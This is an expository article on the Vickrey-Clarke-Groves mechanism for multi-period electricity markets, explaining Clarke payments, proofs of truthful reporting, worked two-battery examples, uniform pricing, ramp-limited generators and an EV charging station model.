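# The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism when bidders report quantities for several time periods

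## How VCG payments work and why honest reporting is a dominant strategy

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism is a rule for making a joint decision when only the participants know what each possible outcome is worth to them. They report their values to a central body, the platform, which picks the outcome with the greatest total reported value. Each participant then pays or receives an amount determined by how its presence affects everyone else. William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves published versions of the rule between 1961 and 1973 while working on different problems. The mechanism belongs to mechanism design, the part of game theory that starts from a desired result and looks for rules that lead self-interested people to produce it.

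Electricity storage is a natural but demanding application. A battery owner who sells energy at six in the evening has less left to sell at eight. A driver who needs a fully charged car by morning cares about the total charge over the night and hardly at all about any single hour. Contracts in such markets often cover many time slots at once, and a bidder's actions in one slot affect its options or costs in another, which is called time coupling. Whether honest reporting is still the best strategy for such bidders depends on the assumptions behind the argument for it.

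### One item and two bids

Suppose two bidders submit sealed bids of 10 and 8 for one item. In a second-price auction, the higher bidder wins and pays 8, the losing bid. Ausubel and Milgrom use these numbers in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* to show that a bidder's own bid determines whether they win, but not the price they pay if they do.

If the item is worth 10 to the first bidder and the rival bids 8, an honest bid of 10 wins at a price of 8, for a gain of 2. A bid of 9 gives the same result, while a bid of 7 loses the item and the gain. If the rival had bid 12, an honest bid would lose, and a bid of 13 would win at a price of 12, for a loss of 2. Underbidding therefore risks missing a good purchase and overbidding risks making a bad one, and neither can lower the price when an honest bid would have won.

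Honest bidding is not a dominant strategy in ordinary sealed bidding, where winners pay what they bid. In *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, Vickrey (1961) analyzed a simple case in which each of N bidders' values is drawn at random from the same uniform distribution starting at zero. In equilibrium, each bidder offers (N − 1)/N of its value, which is half with two bidders and four fifths with five. To bid well, a bidder has to know how many rivals it faces and what they are likely to think the item is worth, whereas in the second-price auction it needs to know only its own value.

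The price of 8 is also the loss that the winner's presence causes the other bidder. Without the winner, the other bidder would have received the item, which it valued at 8, instead of nothing. The same reasoning applies when several identical units are for sale. A bidder that wins two units pays the sum of its competitors' two highest rejected bids. In Ausubel and Milgrom's example, those bids are 12 and 11, so the payment is 23.

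### The general rule

A bidder's type is its private information about its costs, values, available energy and departure time. *Mechanism Design Theory in Control Engineering* (Chremos and Malikopoulos, 2022) gives the standard set-up, in which types determine how much each bidder values each outcome. A report is what the bidder tells the platform about its type, true or not. A schedule specifies what every bidder delivers or receives in every time slot, and the platform chooses one from a set X of feasible schedules.

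Utility is linear in money. If schedule x is worth vᵢ(x) to bidder i and the bidder pays pᵢ, its payoff is vᵢ(x) − pᵢ. Each additional euro the bidder pays reduces its payoff by the same amount, regardless of the schedule or how much it has already spent.

A strategy is dominant if it is at least as good for a bidder as any other strategy, whatever the other bidders do. A mechanism is truthful if honest reporting is a dominant strategy. This requirement is stronger than Nash equilibrium, in which each bidder's strategy need only be a best reply to the strategies the others actually play. A schedule is efficient if no feasible schedule has a higher total value under the bidders' true types.

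Two quantities are enough to write down the payments. Let Oᵢ(x) be the total value that the bidders other than i report for schedule x. Let Aᵢ be the highest total value that those other bidders could reach, by their own reports, if i were absent. The platform chooses the schedule x* with the highest total reported value and charges bidder i

pᵢ = Aᵢ − Oᵢ(x*).

This is the Clarke payment. In the auction with bids of 10 and 8, Aᵢ is 8 for the winner and Oᵢ(x*) is 0, so the winner pays 8. For the loser, both terms are 10, so the loser pays nothing.

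When the bidders are sellers, the platform minimises total reported cost. It pays each seller the lowest total cost it could have achieved without that seller, minus the cost of the other sellers in the chosen schedule. Karaca (2020), in *On the theory and applications of mechanism design and coalitional games*, writes this payment as the seller's own bid plus the saving that its presence brings. In one of his examples, an operator must buy 800 MW. Seller 1 offers 400 MW for $100, seller 2 offers 400 MW for $400, and seller 3 offers 800 MW for $600. The cheapest choice is sellers 1 and 2, for $500. Without seller 1, the operator would have to buy from seller 3 for $600, so seller 1 receives its bid of $100 plus the saving of $100. Seller 2 likewise receives $400 plus $100.

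The Clarke payment is one of a family of payment rules that economists call Groves schemes. The platform could replace Aᵢ with any other amount that depends only on the other bidders' reports. The choice of amount affects how much money each party ends up with, but it doesn't change which report is best for a bidder.

### Why no misreport pays

The proof, which follows Ausubel and Milgrom, holds the reports of all bidders other than i fixed, whether or not they are honest, and compares bidder i's payoff from reporting honestly with its payoff from an arbitrary report. The platform chooses schedule x* if i reports its true value function, vᵢ, and schedule x̂ if i sends the arbitrary report.

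1. The payoff from the report is vᵢ(x̂) − pᵢ. The value is the true one, because the bidder lives with the schedule it gets and not with the one it described.
2. Substituting the Clarke payment gives vᵢ(x̂) − [Aᵢ − Oᵢ(x̂)].
3. Rearranging gives [vᵢ(x̂) + Oᵢ(x̂)] − Aᵢ. The bracket is the total value of the schedule, with i's part at its true value and everyone else's part as reported.
4. This is at most [vᵢ(x*) + Oᵢ(x*)] − Aᵢ. When i reports honestly, the platform maximises exactly the sum in the bracket, so no other feasible schedule can make that sum larger.
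5. The last expression is the payoff from honest reporting.

The bidder therefore wants to maximise the same sum as the platform, less an amount Aᵢ that the bidder cannot influence. Misreporting could only lead the platform to maximise the wrong sum. Because this holds whatever the other bidders report, honest reporting is a dominant strategy. If every bidder reports honestly, the chosen schedule is efficient.

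The term Aᵢ does not depend on the bidder's own declaration, but Oᵢ(x*) does, because the declaration helps determine the schedule. If a bidder exaggerates and so obtains more energy, this leaves the others with a schedule they value less, and the bidder's payment rises by exactly their loss. Chremos and Malikopoulos write that the payment does not depend on the bidder's own declaration, which is strictly true only of Aᵢ.

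Honest reporting is only guaranteed to be at least as good for a bidder as any other report, so a bidder can sometimes misreport without harming itself, as with the bid of 9 in the auction above. Vickrey saw that this could matter, because suppliers who are fairly sure of the range in which the price will settle can distort the parts of their supply curves outside that range. No supplier gains from its own distortion, but each may raise what the others are paid.

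The five steps apply to any kind of schedule, whether it awards a single painting or sets 48 half-hourly quantities for each of a hundred batteries. Ausubel and Milgrom note that any constraint on the allocation can replace the simple supply limit in their model without essentially changing the theory. Karaca proves truthfulness for electricity markets in which supplies may differ by location, duration and scheduled time, the constraints may be nonconvex, and the operator may buy more at a later stage.

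The proof therefore still holds when time slots are linked, whether the links enter through the feasible set X or the valuation vᵢ. Links that are public facts about the grid or the site belong in X, while private ones, such as a battery's capacity or the wear from deep discharge, belong in vᵢ. This function values the whole schedule and need not be a sum of separate values for each slot. A schedule that the battery physically cannot deliver has a prohibitively low value.

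A battery that can charge, idle or discharge in each of 48 half-hours has 3⁴⁸ possible daily schedules, about 8 × 10²², which is too many for a bidder to report a value for each. In practice, a bidder reports a few parameters, such as capacity, starting charge and cost per unit of wear, and the platform uses them to calculate the value of each schedule. The proof still holds, provided that the parameters can describe the bidder's true value function.

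### Why an honest bidder does not lose by taking part

A mechanism is individually rational if an honest bidder never ends up worse off than if it had stayed out. With Clarke payments, an honest bidder i's payoff is [vᵢ(x*) + Oᵢ(x*)] − Aᵢ, which is the best total with i present minus the best total with i absent.

Let y be the best schedule for the others when i is absent. If the platform can still choose y once i has joined, then the best total with i present is at least vᵢ(y) + Oᵢ(y), which equals vᵢ(y) + Aᵢ. Bidder i's payoff is the best total minus Aᵢ, so it is at least vᵢ(y). If being idle while the others follow y costs bidder i nothing, its payoff is at least zero.

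Each of these conditions is needed. Karaca assumes that supplying nothing costs nothing, and notes that plants with shut-down costs or minimum output levels fall outside the assumption. If a seller must keep a crew on call for $50 once it has entered the market, and the platform turns out not to need that seller, the total cost is $50 higher with the seller present than without it, and the formula leaves the seller $50 out of pocket. The market must also be able to manage without any single bidder. If only one battery can serve a street at peak time, the cost of doing without it is infinite or undefined, and so is its payment. Karaca regards this as a mild assumption for electricity markets because it holds for almost all standard network models that engineers use for testing, but it looks less mild for a small local scheme with three or four batteries.

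Individual rationality also explains why the Clarke payment is usually preferred to other Groves schemes. If a platform set the replaceable amount to zero, it would pay each bidder the total reported value of the others. Bidders would still report honestly, but the platform would take heavy losses. The lecture notes *Uniqueness of the VCG Mechanism* derive the Clarke payment from the requirements that honest bidders must not lose by participating and that the platform should not pay bidders to participate. The second requirement suits only auctions in which every bidder is a buyer. When the platform buys from some bidders and sells to others, Clarke payments can leave it with a deficit.

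### What Vickrey, Clarke and Groves each contributed

Vickrey began with a market for a standardised good with too few traders for competition to work. He imagined a public marketing agency that would collect supply curves from sellers and demand curves from buyers, then compute the quantities at which supply equals demand. For the rth unit, a seller would receive the price that would have cleared the market had that seller supplied only r units. Sellers therefore could not raise their profits by understating supply. The mechanism already handled quantities, but only for one good at one time. Vickrey thought it too expensive, because the agency would pay out more than it took in, and saw little chance that anyone would adopt it. He then turned to single items, proposed the second-price sealed-bid auction, and explained why bidders should bid their full value, an argument he said assumed no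 collusion.

Clarke (1971), in *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods*, considered goods that people must consume in common, where each person has a reason to understate their interest and leave others to pay. He proposed charges under which nobody gains by misstating their demand. Tideman and Tullock (1976), in *A Process for Making Social Choices*, called the tax "bizarre" and explained it through choices among a few discrete options. Suppose three households must decide whether to install a shared battery, and that after their share of the cost it is worth +50 to the first, +20 to the second and −60 to the third. The total is +10, so they install it. Without the first household, the total would be −40 and the battery would not be installed. The first household's vote therefore imposes a loss of 40 on the others, so it pays 40. The second pays 10 for the same reason. The third doesn't change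 the outcome and pays nothing, but it still gets a battery it dislikes. Because a household cannot opt out of a decision about the whole building, individual rationality here means only that taking part in the vote does not leave it worse off than abstaining.

*Incentives in Teams* (Groves, 1973) studies a firm whose head coordinates several divisions and depends on their managers for information. Groves first compares familiar pay schemes. A fixed wage for doing the right thing requires the head to know what that was. A share of the firm's profit does not, but it rewards good and bad managers alike. Under Groves's own scheme, each manager receives the division's profit plus the profit the head expects all other divisions to make, given the messages received, minus a constant. Each manager's pay therefore rises and falls with the firm's total profit, and the head does not need to know whether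 the messages are accurate.

Groves proved that honest messages form an equilibrium, which is a weaker result than dominance. They are best for each manager provided that the other managers also follow the optimal plan. The proof also requires the divisions' private circumstances to be statistically independent. According to Holmström's *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains* (1979), Clarke had shown that honesty is a dominant strategy when a single number describes each person's preferences, and Groves and Martin Loeb proved the general result in 1975 for participants who can communicate their preferences in full.

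### Whether another payment rule could do the same

VCG payments have drawbacks, including deficits, but for most purposes no rule outside the Groves family achieves both honest reporting and efficiency. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved this in 1977 for settings where bidders may have any value function, or any continuous one. Real bidders are less varied, so the proof left open whether other rules could work for a narrower range of value functions.

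Holmström closed most of the loophole. He showed that every truthful and efficient mechanism is a Groves scheme if the set of possible value functions is smoothly connected. This means that a continuous path within the set joins any two functions, and that the value of each relevant schedule changes along the path at a well-defined and bounded rate. Any convex set meets this condition, because one can move between two functions by blending them in gradually shifting proportions. For example, if a battery's cost is a wear rate times the energy delivered, and the wear rate can lie anywhere between two bounds, the possible cost functions form a convex set. Ausubel and Milgrom show that if the set also includes a function that assigns zero value to everything, and losing bidders neither pay nor receive anything, the Clarke payment is the only Groves payment possible.

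Their proof tracks a bidder's payoff as its value function changes smoothly from zero, at t = 0, to its actual function, at t = 1. In a truthful mechanism, the bidder's report is already optimal at every t, so a small change in the report has no first-order effect on its payoff. The payoff therefore grows only because the bidder values the schedule it receives more. This growth rate depends on the schedule, not on the payment rule. Two efficient mechanisms choose the same schedule, so the payoffs grow at the same rate in both. Since both payoffs start at zero, they also end up equal. The schedules and payoffs are the same, so the payments are too.

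The second-price auction is a simple example. If a rival bids 8, a bidder whose value is below 8 wins nothing and has a payoff of zero. As its value rises from 8 to 10, the bidder wins the item, and each extra unit of value adds one unit of payoff. Its payoff at a value of 10 is therefore 2, so the price must be 10 − 2 = 8.

Gaps in the set of types break the argument. Suppose everyone knows that the bidder's value is either 5 or 10, and the rival again bids 8. Efficiency requires that the bidder win if its value is 10. Any price from 5 to 10 makes honest reporting optimal, because a bidder with value 10 is willing to pay it and a bidder with value 5 gains nothing by doing so. A seller could therefore charge 9.50. Holmström's own counterexample instead has a continuum of types, and smoothness fails at only one point for each decision. *Revenue-Optimal Efficient Mechanism Design* (2025) uses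 a generalisation of Groves schemes to derive the efficient mechanism with the highest revenue for general type sets, including disconnected ones. This could matter for equipment that comes in fixed sizes, such as batteries built from whole modules.

Holmström regarded his theorem as bad news because anyone who insists on dominant-strategy honesty and exact efficiency must, "for all practical purposes", accept Groves payments and their defects. A weaker honesty requirement does not necessarily help. Ausubel and Milgrom report that if bidders' value functions are drawn independently at random from a smoothly connected set that includes the zero function, and losers again pay nothing, then any mechanism with an efficient equilibrium has the same expected payments as VCG.

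### What the guarantee assumes

Each step of the truthfulness proof rests on conditions that are easy to overlook, and time coupling puts strain on several of them.

- Money enters linearly. The payoff must be value minus payment, with no cash limit and no change in attitude as the sums grow.
- Values are private, in the sense that what a schedule is worth to one bidder does not depend on what another bidder knows.
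- The reports cover every relevant schedule. A bidder that can state only a price per slot, when its costs depend on the whole day, has no honest report to send.
- The platform finds the exact optimum. If it settles for a good approximation, a bidder may be able to steer it to a better schedule by lying.
- Contracts bind. The proof counts the value of the schedule as chosen, so a bidder that can walk away or deliver something else is playing a different game.
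- Bidders know their types when they report. Someone who does not yet know when they will need the car can report honestly only what they expect.
- Each bidder acts alone and under one identity, since an ally or a second account could change the term Aᵢ, which the proof treats as out of reach.

A cash limit can make honest reporting a poor strategy even when only one item is for sale. Suppose a bidder values the item at 10 but has only 6 to spend, and a rival bids 8. If the bidder reports 10, it wins but owes 8, which it cannot pay. Its best option is to bid 6, so the item goes to the rival, who values it less.

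A bidder with limited cash may have no dominant strategy when there are two time slots. Suppose it has 8 in cash and values one slot at 9 and both at 15. If its only rival reports 5 for one slot and 8 for both, an honest bidder wins both slots for 8 and gains 7. Winning one slot would cost 3 and yield a gain of 6. If the rival instead reports 4 for one slot and 9 for both, an honest bidder again wins both slots, but it owes 9 and defaults. It should have understated the value of the second slot, so that it won only one slot for 5 and gained 4. To win both slots against the first rival, the bidder must report that the second slot adds at least 5 to its value. To win exactly one slot against the second rival, it must report that the second slot adds no more than 4. No single report does both, so the bidder has no dominant strategy.

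The proof fails at a different point when a bidder's value depends on other bidders' information. For example, two traders bid for a contract to supply energy tomorrow evening, and each has made a private forecast of the price. Their forecasts are 10 and 8, and the contract is worth a trader's own forecast plus half of the other's, which is 14 to the first and 13 to the second. Neither knows its value without the other's forecast, so the platform asks for the forecasts, computes both values, and charges the winner what the contract is worth to the loser. If both report honestly, the first trader wins, pays 13 and gains 1. If the first trader reports 9 instead of 10, the platform computes values of 13 and 12.5. The first trader still wins, but now pays 12.5 for a contract worth 14 and gains 1.5. Misreporting helps because the first trader's report changes the loser's computed value, which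 sets the payment and which the proof assumes the report cannot affect.

In *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding*, Milgrom and Weber (1982) studied a model in which the winner's payoff may depend on others' preferences and the item's intrinsic quality. They found that in this model an open ascending auction brings higher average prices than a second-price auction, but with private values both sell the item at the second-highest value.

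The platform could fix the problem in the forecasting example by charging the first trader the contract's value to that trader at the lowest forecast that would still have won. That forecast is 8, so the price is 12, and the first trader's report can no longer change it. Reporting honestly is then the trader's best response to an honest rival, though no longer to every possible report. This payment works when a single number captures what each bidder knows. When private information has several dimensions, such as a separate forecast for each hour of the evening, no auction can in general achieve full efficiency.

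## A worked example with two time slots and two batteries

A market with two batteries and two time slots is enough to produce time coupling and small enough to work out by hand. A platform has to buy 1 kWh in each of two evening slots. Sellers A and B each own a battery holding 1 kWh, which they can deliver once, in either slot. Their costs differ between the slots because, for example, a household may need its energy more at one time than at the other. The grid sells any quantity at 12 cents per kWh.

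| Seller | Cost in slot 1 | Cost in slot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 |
| B | 6 | 10 |
| Grid | 12 | 12 |

A is cheaper than B in both slots but can serve only one of them. If A delivers in slot 1 and B in slot 2, the total cost is 4 + 10 = 14. If B delivers in slot 1 and A in slot 2, the total is 6 + 5 = 11. Every schedule that uses the grid costs at least 16, so the efficient schedule is B in slot 1 and A in slot 2. A should wait, even though it is cheaper, because waiting adds 1 to A's cost but would add 4 to B's.

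### VCG payments and a misreport

Without A, the cheapest schedule uses B in slot 1 and the grid in slot 2, at a cost of 18 cents. B's cost in the chosen schedule is 6, so A receives 18 − 6 = 12 and makes a profit of 7. Without B, the cheapest schedule uses A in slot 1 and the grid in slot 2, at a cost of 16. A's cost in the chosen schedule is 5, so B receives 16 − 5 = 11 and makes a profit of 5. The platform pays the batteries 23 cents in total, one cent less than the grid would charge for both units.

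Suppose A reports a cost of 9 for slot 2 instead of 5, hoping for a better price. The schedule B then A now appears to cost 15, so the platform switches to A then B, which costs 14. B's cost in the new schedule is 10, so A's payment falls to 18 − 10 = 8. A delivers in slot 1 at its true cost of 4, and its profit falls from 7 to 4. A smaller exaggeration, such as reporting 7, changes neither the schedule nor the payment.

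B's report and the grid price determine what A is paid for each option: 12 for delivering in slot 2, 8 for delivering in slot 1, and nothing for staying idle. A's own report only determines which option A gets, and reporting honestly gets A the one with the highest profit.

### A separate auction for each slot

The platform could instead run a second-price auction for each slot, in which the lowest bidder wins and receives the second-lowest bid. If there were only one such auction, sellers would have no reason to misreport their costs. If the platform holds the auctions one after the other and both sellers bid their cost in the current slot, A wins slot 1 with a bid of 4 and receives 6. A's battery is then empty, so B wins slot 2 and receives the grid price of 12. The total cost is 14 instead of 11, and A's profit is 2.

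A can do better by bidding 7 in slot 1. B then wins that slot, and A sells in slot 2 at the grid price of 12 for a profit of 7. This also restores the efficient schedule. A's bid of 4 left out the profit A gives up in slot 2 by selling early. Counting that profit, A should sell in slot 1 only for at least 4 + 7 = 11. Similarly, B gives up a profit of 2 in slot 2 and should bid 8. If both bid this way, B wins slot 1 at 11 and A wins slot 2 at 12, which are the VCG payments.

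But to find these bids, the sellers need to know each other's costs and foresee the second auction. Suppose there is also a third battery, C, that can deliver only in slot 2, at a cost of 6. A would then earn only 1 by waiting for slot 2. If A bids 4 in slot 1, it wins, is paid B's bid of 6 and earns 2, so bidding 7 would reduce its profit by 1. B bids 6 in slot 1 with or without C, but A should bid above 6 without C and below 6 with C, so A has no dominant strategy.

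If both auctions are held at once, A can win more than its battery can supply. With honest bids, A wins slot 1 at a price of 6 and slot 2 at a price of 10, and owes 2 kWh from a battery that holds 1. If the platform has to buy the missing unit from the grid, the total cost is at least 16, while B's full battery goes unused. A could avoid this by entering only one auction, but which one earns it more again depends on B. Against B's actual bids, A would earn 2 in slot 1 and 5 in slot 2. If B's costs were 10 and 6 instead, A would earn 6 in slot 1 and 1 in slot 2.

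### False claims of capacity

The VCG mechanism avoids promising A's energy twice only if A reports that it has only 1 kWh. Suppose A claims that it can serve both slots, at a cost of 4 + 5 = 9. This is less than 11, so the platform gives both slots to A and tells B it is not needed. No other seller has a cost in this schedule, so the platform promises A the full 18.

If A delivers 1 kWh in slot 1 and keeps the full payment, it earns 14, twice its honest profit. The platform has to buy the other unit for 12, so it spends 30 in total on energy that the grid would have sold it for 24. The general proof assumes that contracts are binding, but here A can break a contract for 2 kWh without charge, so that contract costs A no more than one for 1 kWh.

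A earns 14 by lying and 7 by being honest, so a fixed penalty for the missing unit would have to exceed 7 to make the lie unprofitable. The platform cannot calculate this figure because it depends on A's private costs, but it can bill A for the replacement instead. If the replacement comes from the grid, A is left with 18 − 12 − 4 = 2. If A gives warning early enough for B to supply slot 1 at its reported cost of 6, A is left with 18 − 6 − 5 = 7, the same as if it had been honest. In general, A's profit under this bill is 18 minus the total cost actually incurred. That total is at least 11, so A cannot earn more than 7 by lying.

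The bill works only if the platform can meter deliveries and collect the money. It can also make an honest seller lose money through bad luck. If B reports truthfully and its battery then fails in slot 1, B receives 11 but owes 12 for power from the grid, so individual rationality no longer holds.

VCG needs no such deterrent against a seller that hides capacity, because the seller can always honour a contract for less than it has. Its report is an ordinary misreport, which the general proof covers. In *Optimal Procurement Auction for Cooperative Production of Virtual Products*, Cong (2020) models producers whose costs and capacity limits are both private. Cong proves that a mechanism from the VCG family is truthful in this setting.

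### What a report has to contain

A's complete report has three entries: 4 for slot 1 alone, 5 for slot 2 alone, and a prohibitively high cost for both. Two separate prices leave out the third entry, which is how A won both simultaneous auctions.

A report must cover every schedule, so the number of entries grows quickly with the number of slots. If a seller delivers either 1 kWh or nothing in each slot and has enough energy for all of them, T slots allow 2ᵀ − 1 schedules other than staying idle, and each additional slot roughly doubles the list. A battery too small to deliver in every slot has fewer possible schedules.

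| Slots | Schedules with 1 kWh | With 2 kWh | With 4 kWh | With enough for every slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| 24 | 24 | 300 | 12,950 | 16,777,215 |
| 48 | 48 | 1,176 | 213,052 | about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ |

Such lists are unnecessary when the cost of a schedule is the sum of the costs in its slots, because 48 costs and a capacity then describe a whole day. In *Market-Based Task Allocation Mechanisms for Limited-Capacity Suppliers*, Dash, Vytelingum and colleagues (2007) consider sellers with a fixed overhead cost, a constant cost per unit and a limited capacity, so three numbers fully describe each seller.

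But suppose a battery with 2 kWh costs 6 to use in slot 1, 10 in slot 2 and 20 in both, because discharging without a pause causes extra wear. No pair of slot costs matches all three figures, so an owner who can report only slot costs has to guess which schedules the platform is likely to consider, which depends on the other sellers.

*Mechanism Designs for Stochastic Resources for Renewable Energy Integration* (2012) compares the two situations for suppliers of renewable energy. If suppliers can report their complete cost functions, a simple variant of VCG is truthful. If each can report only an asking price and a maximum quantity, no mechanism can achieve the efficient result in dominant strategies. An efficient Nash equilibrium still exists, but reaching it depends on what the suppliers expect of one another. Karaca notes a similar weakness in an auction where each bidder submits a single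 price and quantity. A bidder has no single true quantity to declare, and the best quantity to declare depends on the other bids.

### One price per slot

Most electricity markets pay all sellers at the same place and time the same price. Such prices clear the two-battery market if every seller, taking the prices as given, wants to follow its part of the efficient schedule. Let p₁ and p₂ be the prices in the two slots.

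- B must be willing to sell at all and must prefer slot 1, so p₁ ≥ 6 and p₁ − 6 ≥ p₂ − 10.
- A must prefer slot 2, so p₂ − 5 ≥ p₁ − 4.
- The platform must have no reason to buy from the grid, so neither price can exceed 12.

The lowest prices that satisfy these conditions are 6 and 7, and the highest are 11 and 12, which equal the VCG payments to B and A. A's price can rise to 12, above which the grid is cheaper. B's price has to stay 1 below A's, because otherwise A would rather sell in slot 1. B's VCG payment is also 11, because without B, A would move to slot 1, saving 1, and the grid would fill slot 2 for 12.

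Using the highest clearing prices matters for honest reporting. At the lowest clearing prices, B would receive its reported cost of 6 and make no profit, but if it reported 8 for slot 1, it would keep the slot and receive 8.

*Faster Dynamic Auctions via Polymatroid Sum* (2023) describes a wider class of markets, in which raising the price of some items never reduces a buyer's demand for the others. These markets also have a unique lowest set of clearing prices, which is best for buyers, and a unique highest set, which is best for sellers. *Extension of Excess Demand Ascending Auction to Multi-Demand Model* (2026) reviews the case in which each buyer wants at most one item. The two-battery market reverses the roles, with each seller offering one unit.

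Uniform prices no longer match VCG payments when a seller has several units. Suppose seller D holds 2 kWh and can deliver in both slots at a cost of 3 per kWh. Seller E holds 1 kWh and can deliver it in either slot for 6, and the grid still charges 12. D should serve both slots. Neither slot's price can exceed 6, or E would want to sell, so D receives at most 12 under uniform prices. D's VCG payment is 18, because without D the platform would buy one unit from E for 6 and one from the grid for 12. The payments differ because uniform prices limit D to 6 for each unit, but E could replace only one of them at that price.

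D can exploit this by offering only 1 kWh. The platform then has to use E as well, which raises the highest clearing prices to 12 in both slots. D sells one unit for a profit of 9, compared with 12 − 6 = 6 when it offered both. The true cost of supply rises from 6 to 9. Under VCG, D would earn 12 by reporting honestly and 9 by withholding a unit.

*Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026) explains the VCG incentive by breaking the Vickrey auction for identical units into a separate second-price problem for each unit, so that a buyer's bid on one unit does not affect what it pays for another. In a uniform-price auction, by contrast, a bid on one unit can change the price of all of them. *Equitable Auctions* (2024) cites a result by Noussair that a uniform-price auction with two buyers who want two units each has an inefficient equilibrium with no revenue.

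Karaca shows that, for the same bids, the platform never pays more at uniform marginal prices than it would under VCG. The bids may differ, however, because a seller facing marginal prices can gain by inflating its bids and withholding supply, as Karaca also notes.

Some time-coupled markets have no clearing prices. Suppose seller F replaces D, and F pays 10 to start its equipment and 2 for each slot it serves. F can cover both slots for 14, whereas any schedule that uses E costs at least 18. F will sell only if the two prices add up to at least 14, but E stays out only if neither price exceeds 6. No pair of prices meets both conditions, but VCG can still choose F and pay it 18. *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* cites a theorem by Gul and Stacchetti that whenever a buyer's values violate the substitutes condition described above, there are other buyers whose values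 satisfy it and with whom the market has no clearing prices.

### Generators with ramp limits

Power plants have a different kind of time coupling, the ramp limit, which restricts how much a generator can change its output from one interval to the next. *Impact of Ramping Constraints on Electricity Market Outcomes* (Liu and Conejo, 2026) gives an example with six periods and a sudden rise in demand in the fourth. One generator costs $3 per MWh to run and can change its output by 10 MW an hour. It runs at 24 MW in the third period, even though the price is −$4, so that it can reach 34 MW in the fourth, when the price is $11.

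The loss in the third period is acceptable if the higher price is certain to follow. But many operators plan several intervals ahead, settle only the first, and then plan again with new forecasts, so the higher price may never occur. *Ramping Procurement and Bid-Cost Recovery in Real-Time Market* (Chen, Norambuena and Tong, 2026) describes a generator that offers power at $25 and has to produce 420 MW at a price of $10. It loses $6,300 on energy and recovers only $4,000 through a separate payment for its ramping capability.

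Operators usually cover such losses with a make-whole payment, which raises the generator's revenue to the cost stated in its offer. This rewards generators for overstating their costs, because each dollar per MWh added to the offer brings in another dollar per MWh as long as the price is below the offer and the dispatch does not change. In 2013, the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approved a settlement of allegations that a JP Morgan subsidiary had bid manipulatively to collect inflated make-whole payments in California and the Midwest. According to Chen and colleagues, under one strategy these payments made up about 53% of what the company's units received from the Californian operator.

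Chen and colleagues propose paying every generator the highest offer among those running in the interval. Every generator then recovers at least its offer, so the make-whole payments disappear. Chen and colleagues also prove that a price-taking generator, which treats the marginal value of power as unaffected by its own offer, cannot gain by raising its offer above its true cost, provided the offer stays within the price that the other generators' offers would set. The theorem also assumes that the operator solves the whole planning window once, that only one dispatch is optimal, and that the other generators are honest.

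The proof first shows that, within the permitted range, another generator's offer sets the price, so a generator's margin over its true cost does not depend on its own offer. It then shows that a higher offer can only reduce the quantity the generator sells. This second step holds even with ramp limits because, if two output paths respect the limits, so do the path that takes the higher output in each interval and the path that takes the lower. Without this property, a higher offer in one interval could conceivably increase output in another.

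This reasoning does not apply to batteries with limited energy. A can deliver in slot 1 or in slot 2, but taking the higher output in each slot would require 2 kWh. That is why A's higher report for slot 2 increased its sales in slot 1.

The theorem's guarantee is also much weaker than dominance. Honesty is a Nash equilibrium when generators may choose only offers in the permitted range, but a generator whose own offer sets the price may still gain from a dishonest one. Chen and colleagues show that such a generator can gain by offering slightly more than its cost. In the two-battery market, each battery would set the price in its own slot. With honest offers, A would receive only its cost of 5 in slot 2. If it instead offered 9 for slot 1 and 11 for slot 2, it would still serve slot 2 and make a profit of 6.

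Two further papers extend the pricing rule to networks with congested lines. Both raise the price at every location by the same amount, the smallest that lets every running generator recover its offered costs. In *Optimal Uniform Pricing for Multi-Interval Dispatch without Make-Whole Uplifts*, Norambuena-Guzman, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a generator with a true cost of $25 per MWh. When it raised its offer from $25 to $27 and then $29, its net revenue under make-whole payments rose from $18,208 to $18,366 and then $18,524. Under the uniform addition, its net revenue stayed at $18,602. The dispatch did not change in this test and the generator never set the price, so the result provides little evidence about larger exaggerations.

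*Eliminating Make-Whole Uplifts with a Minimum-Cost Uniform Price Adder* (Norambuena-Guzman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives conditions for this pattern. Suppose a generator raises its offer slightly, the dispatch does not change, and another generator still sets the addition. The increase then raises the generator's revenue under make-whole payments. Under the uniform addition, it has no effect on revenue if the price difference between the two generators' locations and the payment for ramping reserves also stay the same. In one simulated interval, each extra dollar in a generator's offer earned it $88.02 under make-whole payments and nothing under the uniform addition. According to the paper, larger deviations may still be profitable.

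In that paper's main simulation, the uniform addition cost consumers $35,700 a day more than make-whole payments. In the earlier paper, it cost them about 21% less than make-whole payments on the same test network, with tight ramp limits and no added congestion. Both comparisons assume honest offers under both rules, which favours make-whole payments if generators would inflate their offers.

Chen and colleagues prove that when the operator keeps replanning, no permitted strategy beats honesty under every possible course of demand, provided that replanning gives the generator the same profits as a single plan for at least one such course. This leaves open whether a generator that knows the pattern of forecast errors could raise its average profit by misreporting. The theorem also doesn't cover generators with market power, whose offers can move prices in several intervals. In Liu and Conejo's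 example, a generator raises its offers in the fifth and sixth periods from $6 to $9. The price in those periods rises to match, and the price in the third falls from −$4 to −$7, which hurts generators that were already running.

Liu and Conejo conclude from a larger case study that ramp limits weaken producers' market power and strengthen consumers'. The evidence is stronger for the claim about producers. In the equilibrium most favourable to producers, ramp limits reduce their total profit by 8%, from $167,422 to $154,051, compared with about 5% under competitive bidding. In the equilibrium most favourable to consumers, ramp limits increase their surplus by $1,010, or less than 0.5%, but they also increase it by $793 when everyone bids competitively.

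## A charging station where drivers report departure times and energy needs

When several electric cars share one grid connection, a car that draws power at noon makes another wait, and a car that has charged by noon needs less in the afternoon. In December 2025, El Amrani and colleagues applied the VCG mechanism directly to this problem. Drivers state their preferences, the station plans the whole day at once, and each driver pays the Clarke payment. The cars can also discharge to sell energy to the grid or to charge each other.

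### Reports, batteries and the shared connection

Each driver n reports four numbers:

- τₙ, the desired departure time.
- qₙ, the desired charge at departure, in kWh.
- αₙ, the cost of a late departure. A one-hour delay costs the driver αₙ dollars.
- βₙ, the cost of leaving with too little charge. A shortfall of 1 kWh costs βₙ dollars.

The model assumes that the station already knows the rest, including each car's charge on arrival, battery size and maximum charging speed.

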